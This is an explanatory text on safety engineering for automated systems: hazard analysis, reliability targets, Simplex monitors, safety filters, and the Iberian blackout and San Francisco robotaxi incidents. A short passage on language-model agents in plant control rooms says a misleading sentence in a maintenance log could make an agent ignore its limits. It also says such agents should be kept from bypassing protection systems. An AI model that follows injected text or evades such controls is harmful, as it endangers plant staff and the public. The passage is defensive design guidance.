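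Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. For the wearer, these are injury or death from low blood sugar, which can cause seizures and loss of consciousness, or from high blood sugar, which can damage tissue and, in extreme cases, kill. Rismani and colleagues also counted lost quality of life, efficiency and money.

The two hazards are the pump delivering more insulin than the body needs at that moment and the pump delivering less. "Sensor failure" is only one possible cause of these hazards, so it does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component this early makes it easy to overlook other causes, and they advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

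The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For an insulin pump, it shows the loop of sensor, algorithm and pump, and the people who influence it. The wearer announces meals and can stop delivery, a clinician chooses the settings, and the manufacturer updates the software. Rismani and colleagues' first diagram gave the patient no control, which suited their experimental design but would omit much of what happens with pumps now on sale.

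A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts go through all four for every command in the diagram. Here are two of the pump's commands:

| How the command is unsafe | Deliver insulin | Suspend insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No extra insulin while glucose is high and rising (too little) | Delivery continues while glucose is low and falling (too much) |
| Given when harmful | A correction dose while an earlier dose is still working (too much) | Delivery stops while glucose is high (too little) |
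| Too early, too late or out of order | A meal dose arrives long after the meal and acts when the food is used up (too little, then too much) | Suspension starts only after glucose is already low (too much) |
| Too long or too short | A raised rate continues after glucose is back on target (too much) | Suspension lasts for many hours (too little) |

Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions for four commands. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that analysts at this stage do not ask what might cause each action or whether a safeguard already exists. This is sensible because they might otherwise remove an action from the list by relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

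The last step is to look for causes. If the pump gives no extra insulin when glucose is high, for example, the algorithm may have received a false reading. Abbott recalled some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors in November 2025 because they read too low. By 7 January 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA describes people harming themselves by acting on the readings, for example by skipping insulin. An algorithm that used the same readings would also withhold insulin the patient needed.

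The reading may also arrive late. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) covers 1,080 pumps whose software could switch to dosing without glucose data after receiving a delayed reading from one model of sensor. In that mode, the pumps still gave background insulin and requested meal doses, but they corrected for high or low glucose only if the wearer entered a blood reading. The FDA attributed the problem to software change control.

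Even when the algorithm's command is correct, a blocked tube or damaged pump may stop the insulin from reaching the body. Designers may also have trained the algorithm towards the wrong goal. Rismani and colleagues give the example of rewarding it for lowering glucose quickly at the expense of the patient's long-term health, which would tend to cause overdoses.

An overdose can also happen when nothing is broken. A wearer notices a high reading, gets impatient and injects insulin by hand. The algorithm has no record of the injection and gives its own correction, so the wearer receives two doses that would each have been reasonable alone but are too much together.

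Analysts turn these scenarios into requirements, each of which they can trace back to a hazard:

- The pump must not increase insulin while glucose is below target and falling and plenty of insulin is still active.
- It must stop delivery when glucose falls below a limit set for that patient.
- It must not reduce insulin while glucose is high and rising and little insulin is active.
- It must not base a dose on a reading that is too old or physically implausible.
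- It must warn the wearer at once when automatic correction stops, and again until it resumes.
- The wearer must have a quick way to record an injection, and the algorithm must count it.

The first three requirements are plain-language versions of rules by Zhou and colleagues, who wrote twelve and tuned the limits to each simulated patient. They assumed that the sensor data were correct or protected by some other method. Following all twelve rules would therefore not have helped someone wearing a faulty Abbott sensor, so the fourth requirement has to cover that case.

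An STPA can also miss problems that fall outside the boundary the analysts draw. Rismani and colleagues found problems such as caregivers misreading alerts only when they widened their boundary to include patient care. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found, plus many other scenarios, and cost much less. But they developed the method, and most of the evidence they cite is presentations at workshops devoted to it, so the claim needs independent confirmation. STPA also produces no probabilities, so engineers who have to show that a relay or a valve is reliable enough still need a fault tree.

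### The same analysis in a car, a battery and a power station

A grid battery stores electricity and returns it when the grid runs short. A feedwater controller regulates the water that replaces what a power station boils into steam. Analysts can examine the commands of both in the same way as those of an insulin pump, although neither has much in common with one. Each row below gives one example in which no part has failed.

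| System | Hazard | Unsafe command | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Car moves near children crossing | Drive on while a school bus has its stop arm out | Software classes the waiting car as blocking the bus, and another feature clears the road | Stay stopped while the arm is out, whatever other features request |
| Grid battery controller | Supply falls further behind demand | Charge while the grid's frequency is low | Trading software buys power because it is cheap | No trading command may start charging below a set frequency |
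| Feedwater controller | Too little water to carry heat away | Cut the flow while steam leaves faster than water enters | Falling pressure makes bubbles in the water expand, so the level reads high | Keep the flow up while the amount of water is falling, whatever the level gauge reads |

The four questions and the search for causes are the same in each field, but the hazards, safe states and time limits differ. Filling in a row takes someone who knows the field well enough to understand, for example, why boiling water can give a misleading level reading.

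### From tolerable risk to a target

Engineers next have to decide how rarely each safety function may fail. Imagine a container of grid batteries that would overheat and release explosive gas once in ten years if nothing intervened. A safety function disconnects the batteries and ventilates the container. An explosion would kill anyone standing next to it, and the operator has decided that one such death in 20,000 years is tolerable. (All these figures are invented.)

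required risk reduction = frequency of harm without the safety function ÷ tolerable frequency

If someone is always beside the container, harm would occur once in ten years, so the required reduction is 20,000 ÷ 10, or 2,000. The safety function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. If someone is there only a tenth of the time, one failure in 200 demands is acceptable. This discount is easy to abuse because technicians tend to visit a battery container when it is malfunctioning, so the chance that someone is nearby during an explosion may be far higher than a tenth.

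IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function must be. It has one scale for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that act often or continuously, such as steering.

| Level | Failures on demand (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
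| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The battery function needs SIL 3 at full exposure and SIL 2 with the discount. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year.

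Carmakers use a related scheme in ISO 26262, which grades hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, meaning whether the driver could still prevent the harm. A driverless car has no driver, so its functions can't receive the lower risk rating that ordinary cars get when a driver could intervene.

These numbers suit hardware that wears out at random. A programming error is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Standards therefore mainly require more careful software development when a failure would have worse consequences. Aviation guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025).

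### Who decides what is tolerable

No calculation can supply the figure of one death in 20,000 years. British law has the most developed answer to how safe is safe enough, which is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a 1949 court case about a mine, employers have had to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, added rough limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator does not usually press for further reductions. ALARP matters most between these limits.

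The usual proposed standard for driverless cars is "better than a human driver". American roads have recently had roughly 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 2.8 million hours, which would fall in the SIL 2 band. This comparison overstates how safe human drivers are, because it includes only their fatal failures, while SILs cover all dangerous failures, most of which kill nobody.

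There is a good argument for accepting automated cars once they are safer than the human drivers they replace, because more people would die during the years spent perfecting them. But the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with bad brakes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison, with "careful and competent" human drivers. An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. An automated car could halve deaths among its passengers and double them among wheelchair users, yet still reduce deaths overall.

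Other industries face much stricter tests. Under the US nuclear regulator's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. A reactor's neighbours did not choose the risk, and one accident could affect a whole region. Pedestrians don't choose to share the street with driverless cars either, so comparison with human drivers is hard to defend as the only test.

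The two approaches could have led to different decisions in Austin, where the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were loading. Under a human benchmark, Waymo could refuse if its cars passed stopped buses less often than human drivers did. Under ALARP, it would have had to show that losing a few hours of service a day was grossly disproportionate to the danger to children. It might have been able to show this. A human benchmark is a reasonable minimum if it applies to each exposed group separately and is combined with a duty to make further affordable improvements.

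### From the system to the learned component

Pai shows how to derive a safety target for a neural network from the target for the system that contains it. The example is an aircraft system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the pilots. Because pilots also look out for the signs, a missed warning counts as a minor failure, which is allowed once in 1,000 flight hours. Using a fault tree and assuming two signs on an average flight, Pai sets the neural network's limit at one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

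The camera supplies twelve images before the aircraft gets too close to stop. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it misses the sign when seven or more images fail. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten thus appears to miss signs at a quarter of the target rate. The highest p that meets the target is about 0.124.

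But twelve images of one sign, taken seconds apart in the same fog, are not independent. If the component detects the sign either in all twelve or in none, it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai concedes that the independence assumption is false but defends it as a way to set requirements, not to prove that a component meets them. This is acceptable only because Pai also keeps the limit on whole missed signs as a requirement, since a network could pass the per-image test and still miss too many signs. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work, although pilots who get too many may start ignoring the warnings.

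Even a correct miss rate can mislead if it is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each process 10,000 images, of which 100 show people in wheelchairs at night. Detector A makes 50 errors on the ordinary images and 50 on the rare ones, so it is 99.0 percent accurate. Detector B makes 150 and 5, so it is about 98.5 percent accurate. What counts is the expected harm:

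expected harm = Σ (number of errors in a situation × chance that such an error causes harm)

Suppose an ordinary error leads to a collision once in 1,000 times, because the car usually gets another look, and a rare error leads to one once in ten times. Detector A then causes 5.05 collisions and detector B causes 0.65, so detector B is nearly eight times safer even though it is less accurate.

Training tends to produce something like detector A. The National Academies committee explains that learning methods keep the overall error rate low by reducing mistakes on common cases, even when this increases mistakes on rare ones. The overall error rate then rises if the rare cases become more common, for instance when a hospital with many military veterans starts using a system trained at a university hospital.

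### Scenarios and data as a specification

Engineers therefore need a list of the kinds of situation and a separate safety target for each. Carmakers list the situations in scenario catalogues. An entry starts as a short description, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. Engineers then set the conditions it covers (a gap of 5 to 40 metres, a speed difference of up to 60 kilometres an hour, a wet or dry road) and pick exact values to test.

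The people collecting training data can also use the catalogue to decide what to look for. Five kinds of light, four of weather, six of pedestrian, five degrees of concealment and four distances make 2,400 combinations. At 100 examples each, that is 240,000 images, a modest number for a carmaker. But a fleet may record thousands of adults in sunshine before it records one half-hidden child in fog. A data requirement should therefore set a minimum for each combination instead of a total, and specify what to do if a combination has no examples. The developers can stage the scene, simulate it, or keep the car out of those conditions.

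Even a catalogue with every combination filled can miss hazards. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Its developers could have had plenty of pictures of both animals and missed the problem, unless they had required pictures of bears without snow and dogs with it. The committee also notes that roads and hospitals are open worlds, where new vehicles and new diseases keep appearing even inside the operating domain. A catalogue therefore needs a procedure for adding missing entries, and engineers should revisit the hazard analysis after each addition.

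### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no list of hazards could be complete for certain systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system is prone to unforeseeable accidents if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device adds a part that can interact with the others.

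Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main feedwater pumps stopped, and the emergency supply was blocked by closed valves. A relief valve then stuck open, but a lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Operators misread a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

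System safety engineers accept much of Perrow's description but not his conclusion. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2004), Marais, Dulac and Leveson objected that he treated redundancy as almost the only remedy, although engineers can also design systems with fewer interactions and more slack. The relief valve at Three Mile Island supports their objection. A control structure diagram would have shown a command going to the valve but no information about its position coming back. This gap is easy to notice in hindsight, but it would be harder to find beforehand in a real plant's diagram, which has hundreds of arrows.

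Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, replied with evidence on how people worked in organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including air traffic control, navy aircraft carriers and the company that operates the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt landings on noticing a danger. They also found that these organisations trained constantly, rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes, and tended to let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency.

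Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of the American nuclear weapons system, which had many of the features that the Berkeley group admired. He found a long series of near-accidents. In one, in October 1962, radar operators reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

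Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems is hard to test because he didn't say how often they would happen. He classed aircraft as such systems, and airliners have since become very safe, so complexity and tight coupling evidently don't prevent a technology from being made safe. The Berkeley findings may not transfer well to new systems. Aircraft carrier crews repeat the same operations every day with equipment that changes slowly, whereas a driverless car's software can change every few weeks.

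Perrow's work is most useful for identifying what to look for. An insulin pump is loosely coupled in one respect, since glucose takes time to respond and the wearer can often step in. A protection relay on the grid acts within a tenth of a second, so engineers have to plan its response in advance. Designers can also change how tightly a system is coupled and how complex its interactions are. For example, if the grid battery's trading software cannot start charging during a frequency drop, analysts have one fewer interaction to analyse.

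## Containing wrong decisions by design

A hazard analysis lists dangerous commands, but a computer can still give them. Engineers therefore try to design the rest of the system so that a wrong decision does little or no harm. They can install a separate device that shuts the process down, hand control to simpler software, correct a command before it reaches the machinery, or prevent the decision software from giving dangerous commands.

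These methods can all fail in two ways. Whatever caused the decision software's error may cause the safeguard to err too, or the state the safeguard puts the system in may be unsafe.

### Separating control from protection

A nuclear reactor has separate control and protection systems. The control system continually adjusts rods and valves to hold the power where operators want it. The protection system compares a few measurements, such as pressure and neutron count, with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down only if a measurement goes beyond its limit. American regulations require designers to separate the two systems enough that the protection system remains adequate if any single part of the control system fails.

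A typical protection system has four sets of sensors and trips the reactor when any two show unsafe readings, so one broken sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. In most pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut also drops them into the core.

The Therac-20's independent circuits provided this kind of protection, and they worked without information about the software's faults. This makes the approach attractive for machine learning, because a device that compares a pressure with a limit is far easier to check than a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to restrict what the learned controller may do, not to verify it.

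However, an unnecessary trip can lose a power station a day's output, and a car that made an emergency stop every time it detected a possible problem would cause crashes behind it. Engineers therefore also use safeguards that take over for a few seconds and then hand control back.

### A simple fallback and a rule for switching

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally developed to test new control software on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that switches between them.

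The switching rule is the hard part, because the monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not yet broken any safety rule, because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can always succeed.

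Take a car driving at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a broken-down lorry. Its fallback is full braking, which takes 6 metres a second off its speed every second. With speed v and braking b:

braking distance = v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

The car can recover as long as the gap is at least that long. But the monitor only checks at intervals, so it has to switch a little early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique of shrinking the recoverable set by the most that can change between two checks. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller might be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. Between checks, the car covers 2 metres and gains enough speed to add another metre to its braking distance. The monitor should therefore start full braking when the gap falls below about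 37 metres.

It also needs a different, more cautious threshold for handing control back. Otherwise it might switch back and forth many times a second, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

A system built on the same principle has saved a pilot's life. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person, but the system could have corrected a neural network in the same way, because it acted only on where the aircraft was heading.

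Hobbs and colleagues also point out that engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again each time they change the main controller. This is useful when developers often retrain a car's controller, because the evidence about the monitor and the brakes remains valid. They add that a safeguard should not replace reasonable confidence in the main controller.

Most of the evidence for Simplex with neural networks comes from laboratories. Nesti and colleagues tried it on a balancing pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and lidar, and found that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned part. They could calculate a recoverable set for the pendulum, but used rougher limits for the rover, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. A car in traffic is much more like the rover. If engineers make the recoverable set too small, the fallback keeps interrupting unnecessarily,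 and if they make it too large, the fallback takes over too late.

Sometimes even the fallback controller is too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. The fallback controller keeps proposing escape plans, and the monitor accepts a new command only if it has checked that an escape plan can safely follow it. If the next plan fails the check, the machine carries out the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the method prevented collisions.

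### Safety filters

A safety filter changes a command only as much as necessary, instead of switching to another controller. For the car above, let h be the spare distance, meaning the gap d to the lorry minus the braking distance:

h = d − v² / (2b)

The car can still stop in time as long as h is not negative. The control barrier condition restricts how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Engineers choose the number α. While there is plenty of spare distance, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. The gap shrinks at speed v, and an acceleration a lengthens the braking distance at a rate of v·a/b. Putting these into the condition and rearranging gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

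a ≤ b · (α·h / v − 1)

At 20 metres a second, with α set to 0.5 per second, the results are:

| Gap to the lorry | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 66.7 m | +4 (the car may speed up) |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | 0 (it may hold its speed) |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | −2 (gentle braking) |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −5 (hard braking) |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 (full braking) |

If the learned controller is already braking harder than this, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest permitted command. The Simplex car could keep its speed until 37 metres and then had to brake as hard as it could, whereas the car with the filter starts slowing at about 73 metres. However, the filter intervenes earlier and more often, and it can "chatter", or turn on and off in quick succession. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time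 Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason for preferring Simplex on small real-time computers.

The filter is reliable only if the numbers in it are accurate. Suppose ice cuts the car's maximum deceleration from 6 metres per second squared to 2, so that the braking distance is 100 metres. At a gap of 100 metres, the car already needs full braking, but a filter set for dry asphalt would let it accelerate. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it. Engineers can set the filter for the weakest braking the car might ever have, but the car would then drive very slowly on dry roads.

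The filter also needs a measurement of the distance d. If it gets d from the same camera software as the main controller, and that software fails to recognise the lorry, both treat the road as empty.

### Hard limits on authority

It is often simpler to limit what the software can do in the first place. An insulin pump can have a maximum dose that its algorithm cannot change. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing limited how far the MCAS software could move the tail. Such a limit has to be outside the software it restricts and apply to totals as well as single commands. A pump limited to 2 units of insulin per dose can still give 10 units in an hour through five doses.

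These points matter for language-model agents, which some operators may want to move from document searches to control-room tasks. CISA and its partners advise keeping such models out of safety decisions, but operators who follow that advice could still use them for many other tasks, such as proposing a new target for a boiler's water level. There is little operating experience with these agents, so the case for strict limits is based mainly on past problems with other untrusted controllers.

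Telling an agent to stay below 90 percent power doesn't set a hard limit, because the agent has to interpret and obey the instruction. A misleading sentence in a maintenance log might make it disregard the instruction. If the agent only reads plant data, engineers can connect it through a data diode, which physically lets information out of the control network but not in. If the agent may change settings, an ordinary controller should accept changes only to a short list of settings, within a fixed range and at a limited rate.

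Even permitted commands can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent might take a cooling pump out of service for maintenance while its backup is already dismantled. The controller therefore has to check each command against the current state of the plant. The agent should not be able to change trip limits, silence alarms or bypass the protection system, however well it performs its other tasks.

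### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Limits and filters catch commands that break a rule someone could write down, but many wrong decisions look ordinary. For example, a car driving down a street at 30 kilometres an hour looks normal even if its software has failed to recognise a child in front of it. Developers therefore try to build detectors for situations that a component cannot handle reliably.

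*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show that "out-of-distribution" can mean several things. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car made for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may hardly appear in the training images. The network may also have failed to learn another sign despite having enough examples. An operating-domain detector, which might use satellite positioning to locate the car and a camera to check for fog, can help only with the Chinese sign.

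For the others, developers use novelty detectors. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers. The detector raises an alarm when the distance between this list and those of familiar images exceeds a threshold, or when the network's confidence in its answer falls below one.

A network learns to represent only the differences it needed in training, which is why the National Academies committee calls such networks "lazy". If every lorry in the training images was upright, for example, the network did not need to represent which way up a lorry is. It might then convert an overturned lorry into numbers similar to those from the training images, and the alarm would not go off.

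Detectors' measured error rates depend heavily on the test. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant set their detectors to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures. On one test with small photographs, a simple detector wrongly accepted 34.7 percent of the unfamiliar pictures, and their improved one accepted 4.3 percent. A detector at this setting rejects 5 percent of familiar pictures, which on a camera taking ten pictures a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Later researchers found that detectors do much worse when the unfamiliar objects closely resemble familiar ones, which is common in traffic.

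Nobody can fully validate a novelty detector before release. If engineers have pictures of a new kind of vehicle, they will usually want to train the network on them, and the vehicle is then no longer new to it. They can hold some pictures back as a test, but the result applies only if future surprises resemble the ones they thought of. The National Academies committee concluded that engineers cannot check this assumption before deployment. Operating-domain detectors have a milder form of the same problem, because engineers have to collect examples of every way the system could leave its domain.

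These detectors are still useful if the response to an alarm is mild. The committee recommends that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down as it approaches, and perhaps turn up its headlights, until it has a better view. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, so developers can use a sensitive detector.

### When one cause defeats both

Suppose a driving system makes one hazardous error in 1,000 hours, and a monitor fails to catch 1 percent of errors. If the two fail independently:

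10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ uncaught errors an hour

That is one in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the errors have causes that defeat the monitor as well, such as sun glare that blinds a camera both of them use. The monitor catches none of those errors, and it still misses 1 percent of the rest:

10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ uncaught errors an hour

The system is now about eleven times as dangerous, with an uncaught error roughly every 9,200 hours. If the monitor missed only 0.1 percent of the independent errors instead of 1 percent, the rate of uncaught errors would fall only from 1.09 to 1.01 per 10,000 hours. Reducing the share of errors with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth, with the original monitor, would cut the rate to about 0.2. Engineers should therefore usually work on making the monitor different from the controller before making it more accurate.

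The shared fraction can be higher than a tenth for software, because people tend to make similar mistakes. For hardware, guidance in IEC 61508 uses fractions between about 0.5 and 10 percent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Even the worst program was right on about 99 percent of a million inputs, but several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures have even more in common than two students, so they may fail together even more often.

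*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that a backup should use a different method or a different kind of sensor from the system it backs up. For example, a radar can measure the distance to a lorry even if the camera network has not recognised it as one.

The controller and fallback can also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating system fault crashes the fallback or the switching module, Simplex no longer provides protection. Nesti and colleagues address this by running the neural network and the safety functions under separate, strictly isolated operating systems. But both operating systems run on a single chip, so chip damage or a power loss could still stop them both.

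### What there is to fall back on

A monitor that works perfectly still needs somewhere safe to take the system, and the choices differ a great deal:

| System | Fallback | What the fallback still needs | What happens if many units do it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Stop, preferably out of traffic | A suitable place, and later someone to restart or collect the car | Blocked streets |
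| Nuclear reactor | Trip | Cooling, and therefore usually electricity | The grid loses a large supply |
| Ventilator | Breathe for the patient at a fixed, simple setting | Power, air and staff nearby | Staff may not reach every patient in time |
| Generator | Disconnect from the grid | Enough other generators to carry on | Possibly a blackout |

A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after a trip and roughly 15 megawatts a day later. At Fukushima in March 2011, the earthquake tripped the running reactors as intended and cut the site's outside power. The emergency generators were backups for each other, but nearly all of them were within reach of the same tsunami. It flooded most of them, and three cores melted.

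A ventilator must not stop while a patient depends on it, because brain damage can begin within minutes. Its designers can have it fall back from a complex algorithm to a fixed rate and pressure, and sound an alarm so that staff can take over with a hand-operated breathing bag kept at the bedside. This safeguard relies partly on staff, so it fails if nobody is close enough to hear the alarm.

The last column of the table is the easiest to neglect because engineers usually design and test one unit at a time. In 2025, a group of generators and a fleet of cars showed why it matters.

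### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in Europe's most severe blackout for over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. The equipment was conventional, and much of the trouble came from the generators' own protection systems.

The voltage on a power line depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Generators that absorb reactive power hold the voltage down. When the voltage gets too high, protective devices disconnect a generator before it is damaged. If that generator was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage further for the generators still connected.

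At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed within about two seconds by 928 megawatts across several provinces. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grid lost its last connection to the rest of Europe at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada trip.

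Spain's rules left very little room between normal operation and disconnection. They let the voltage on the main lines reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in Portugal, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some generators disconnected below the required level, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. An owner could therefore follow the rules when protecting equipment and still help bring down the grid, much as happened with the solar inverters in California and Texas.

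The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers. It worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, but the initial problem was high voltage, which cutting off customers tends to make worse.

Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

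Generators still need their protection, because overvoltage can wreck a transformer that takes months to replace. The panel recommended that Spain keep its voltage in the narrower European range, switch shunt reactors automatically, and have grid operators check generators' protection settings. It also wanted operators to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before the same settings cause trouble in an emergency. The panel's simulations support this focus on controlling voltage. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more heavy rotating machinery, which many people had proposed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

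### The stopped cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests caused a backlog, which left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

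For one car at one broken light, waiting is a sensible precaution. But the power cut presented hundreds of cars with the same problem on the same afternoon. Imagine ten helpers who each need half a minute per request, so that they can answer 20 a minute. If 300 cars send a request within five minutes, 200 are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits another ten minutes. (These figures are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote helpers it has for each car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.)

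Waymo (2026) later told California's regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars had stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

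*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

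Several safeguards failed together because they depended on the same electricity. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted, and a car without a connection cannot get remote help. Waymo's facilities had lost power too. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but most of the reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., because the suspension did not remove cars already on the road. Some Waymo cars were blocking others. A post on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggested that such jams may be hard to clear if an operator treats every car as independent.

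Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reported that a director told the supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This should work for the next power cut, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, and it would not help if an earthquake led hundreds of cars to send requests about rubble. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should at least let it react sooner. A broader precaution would be to limit how many cars may depend on remote help at once, and to have any car that gets no answer within a set time move out of traffic if it can.

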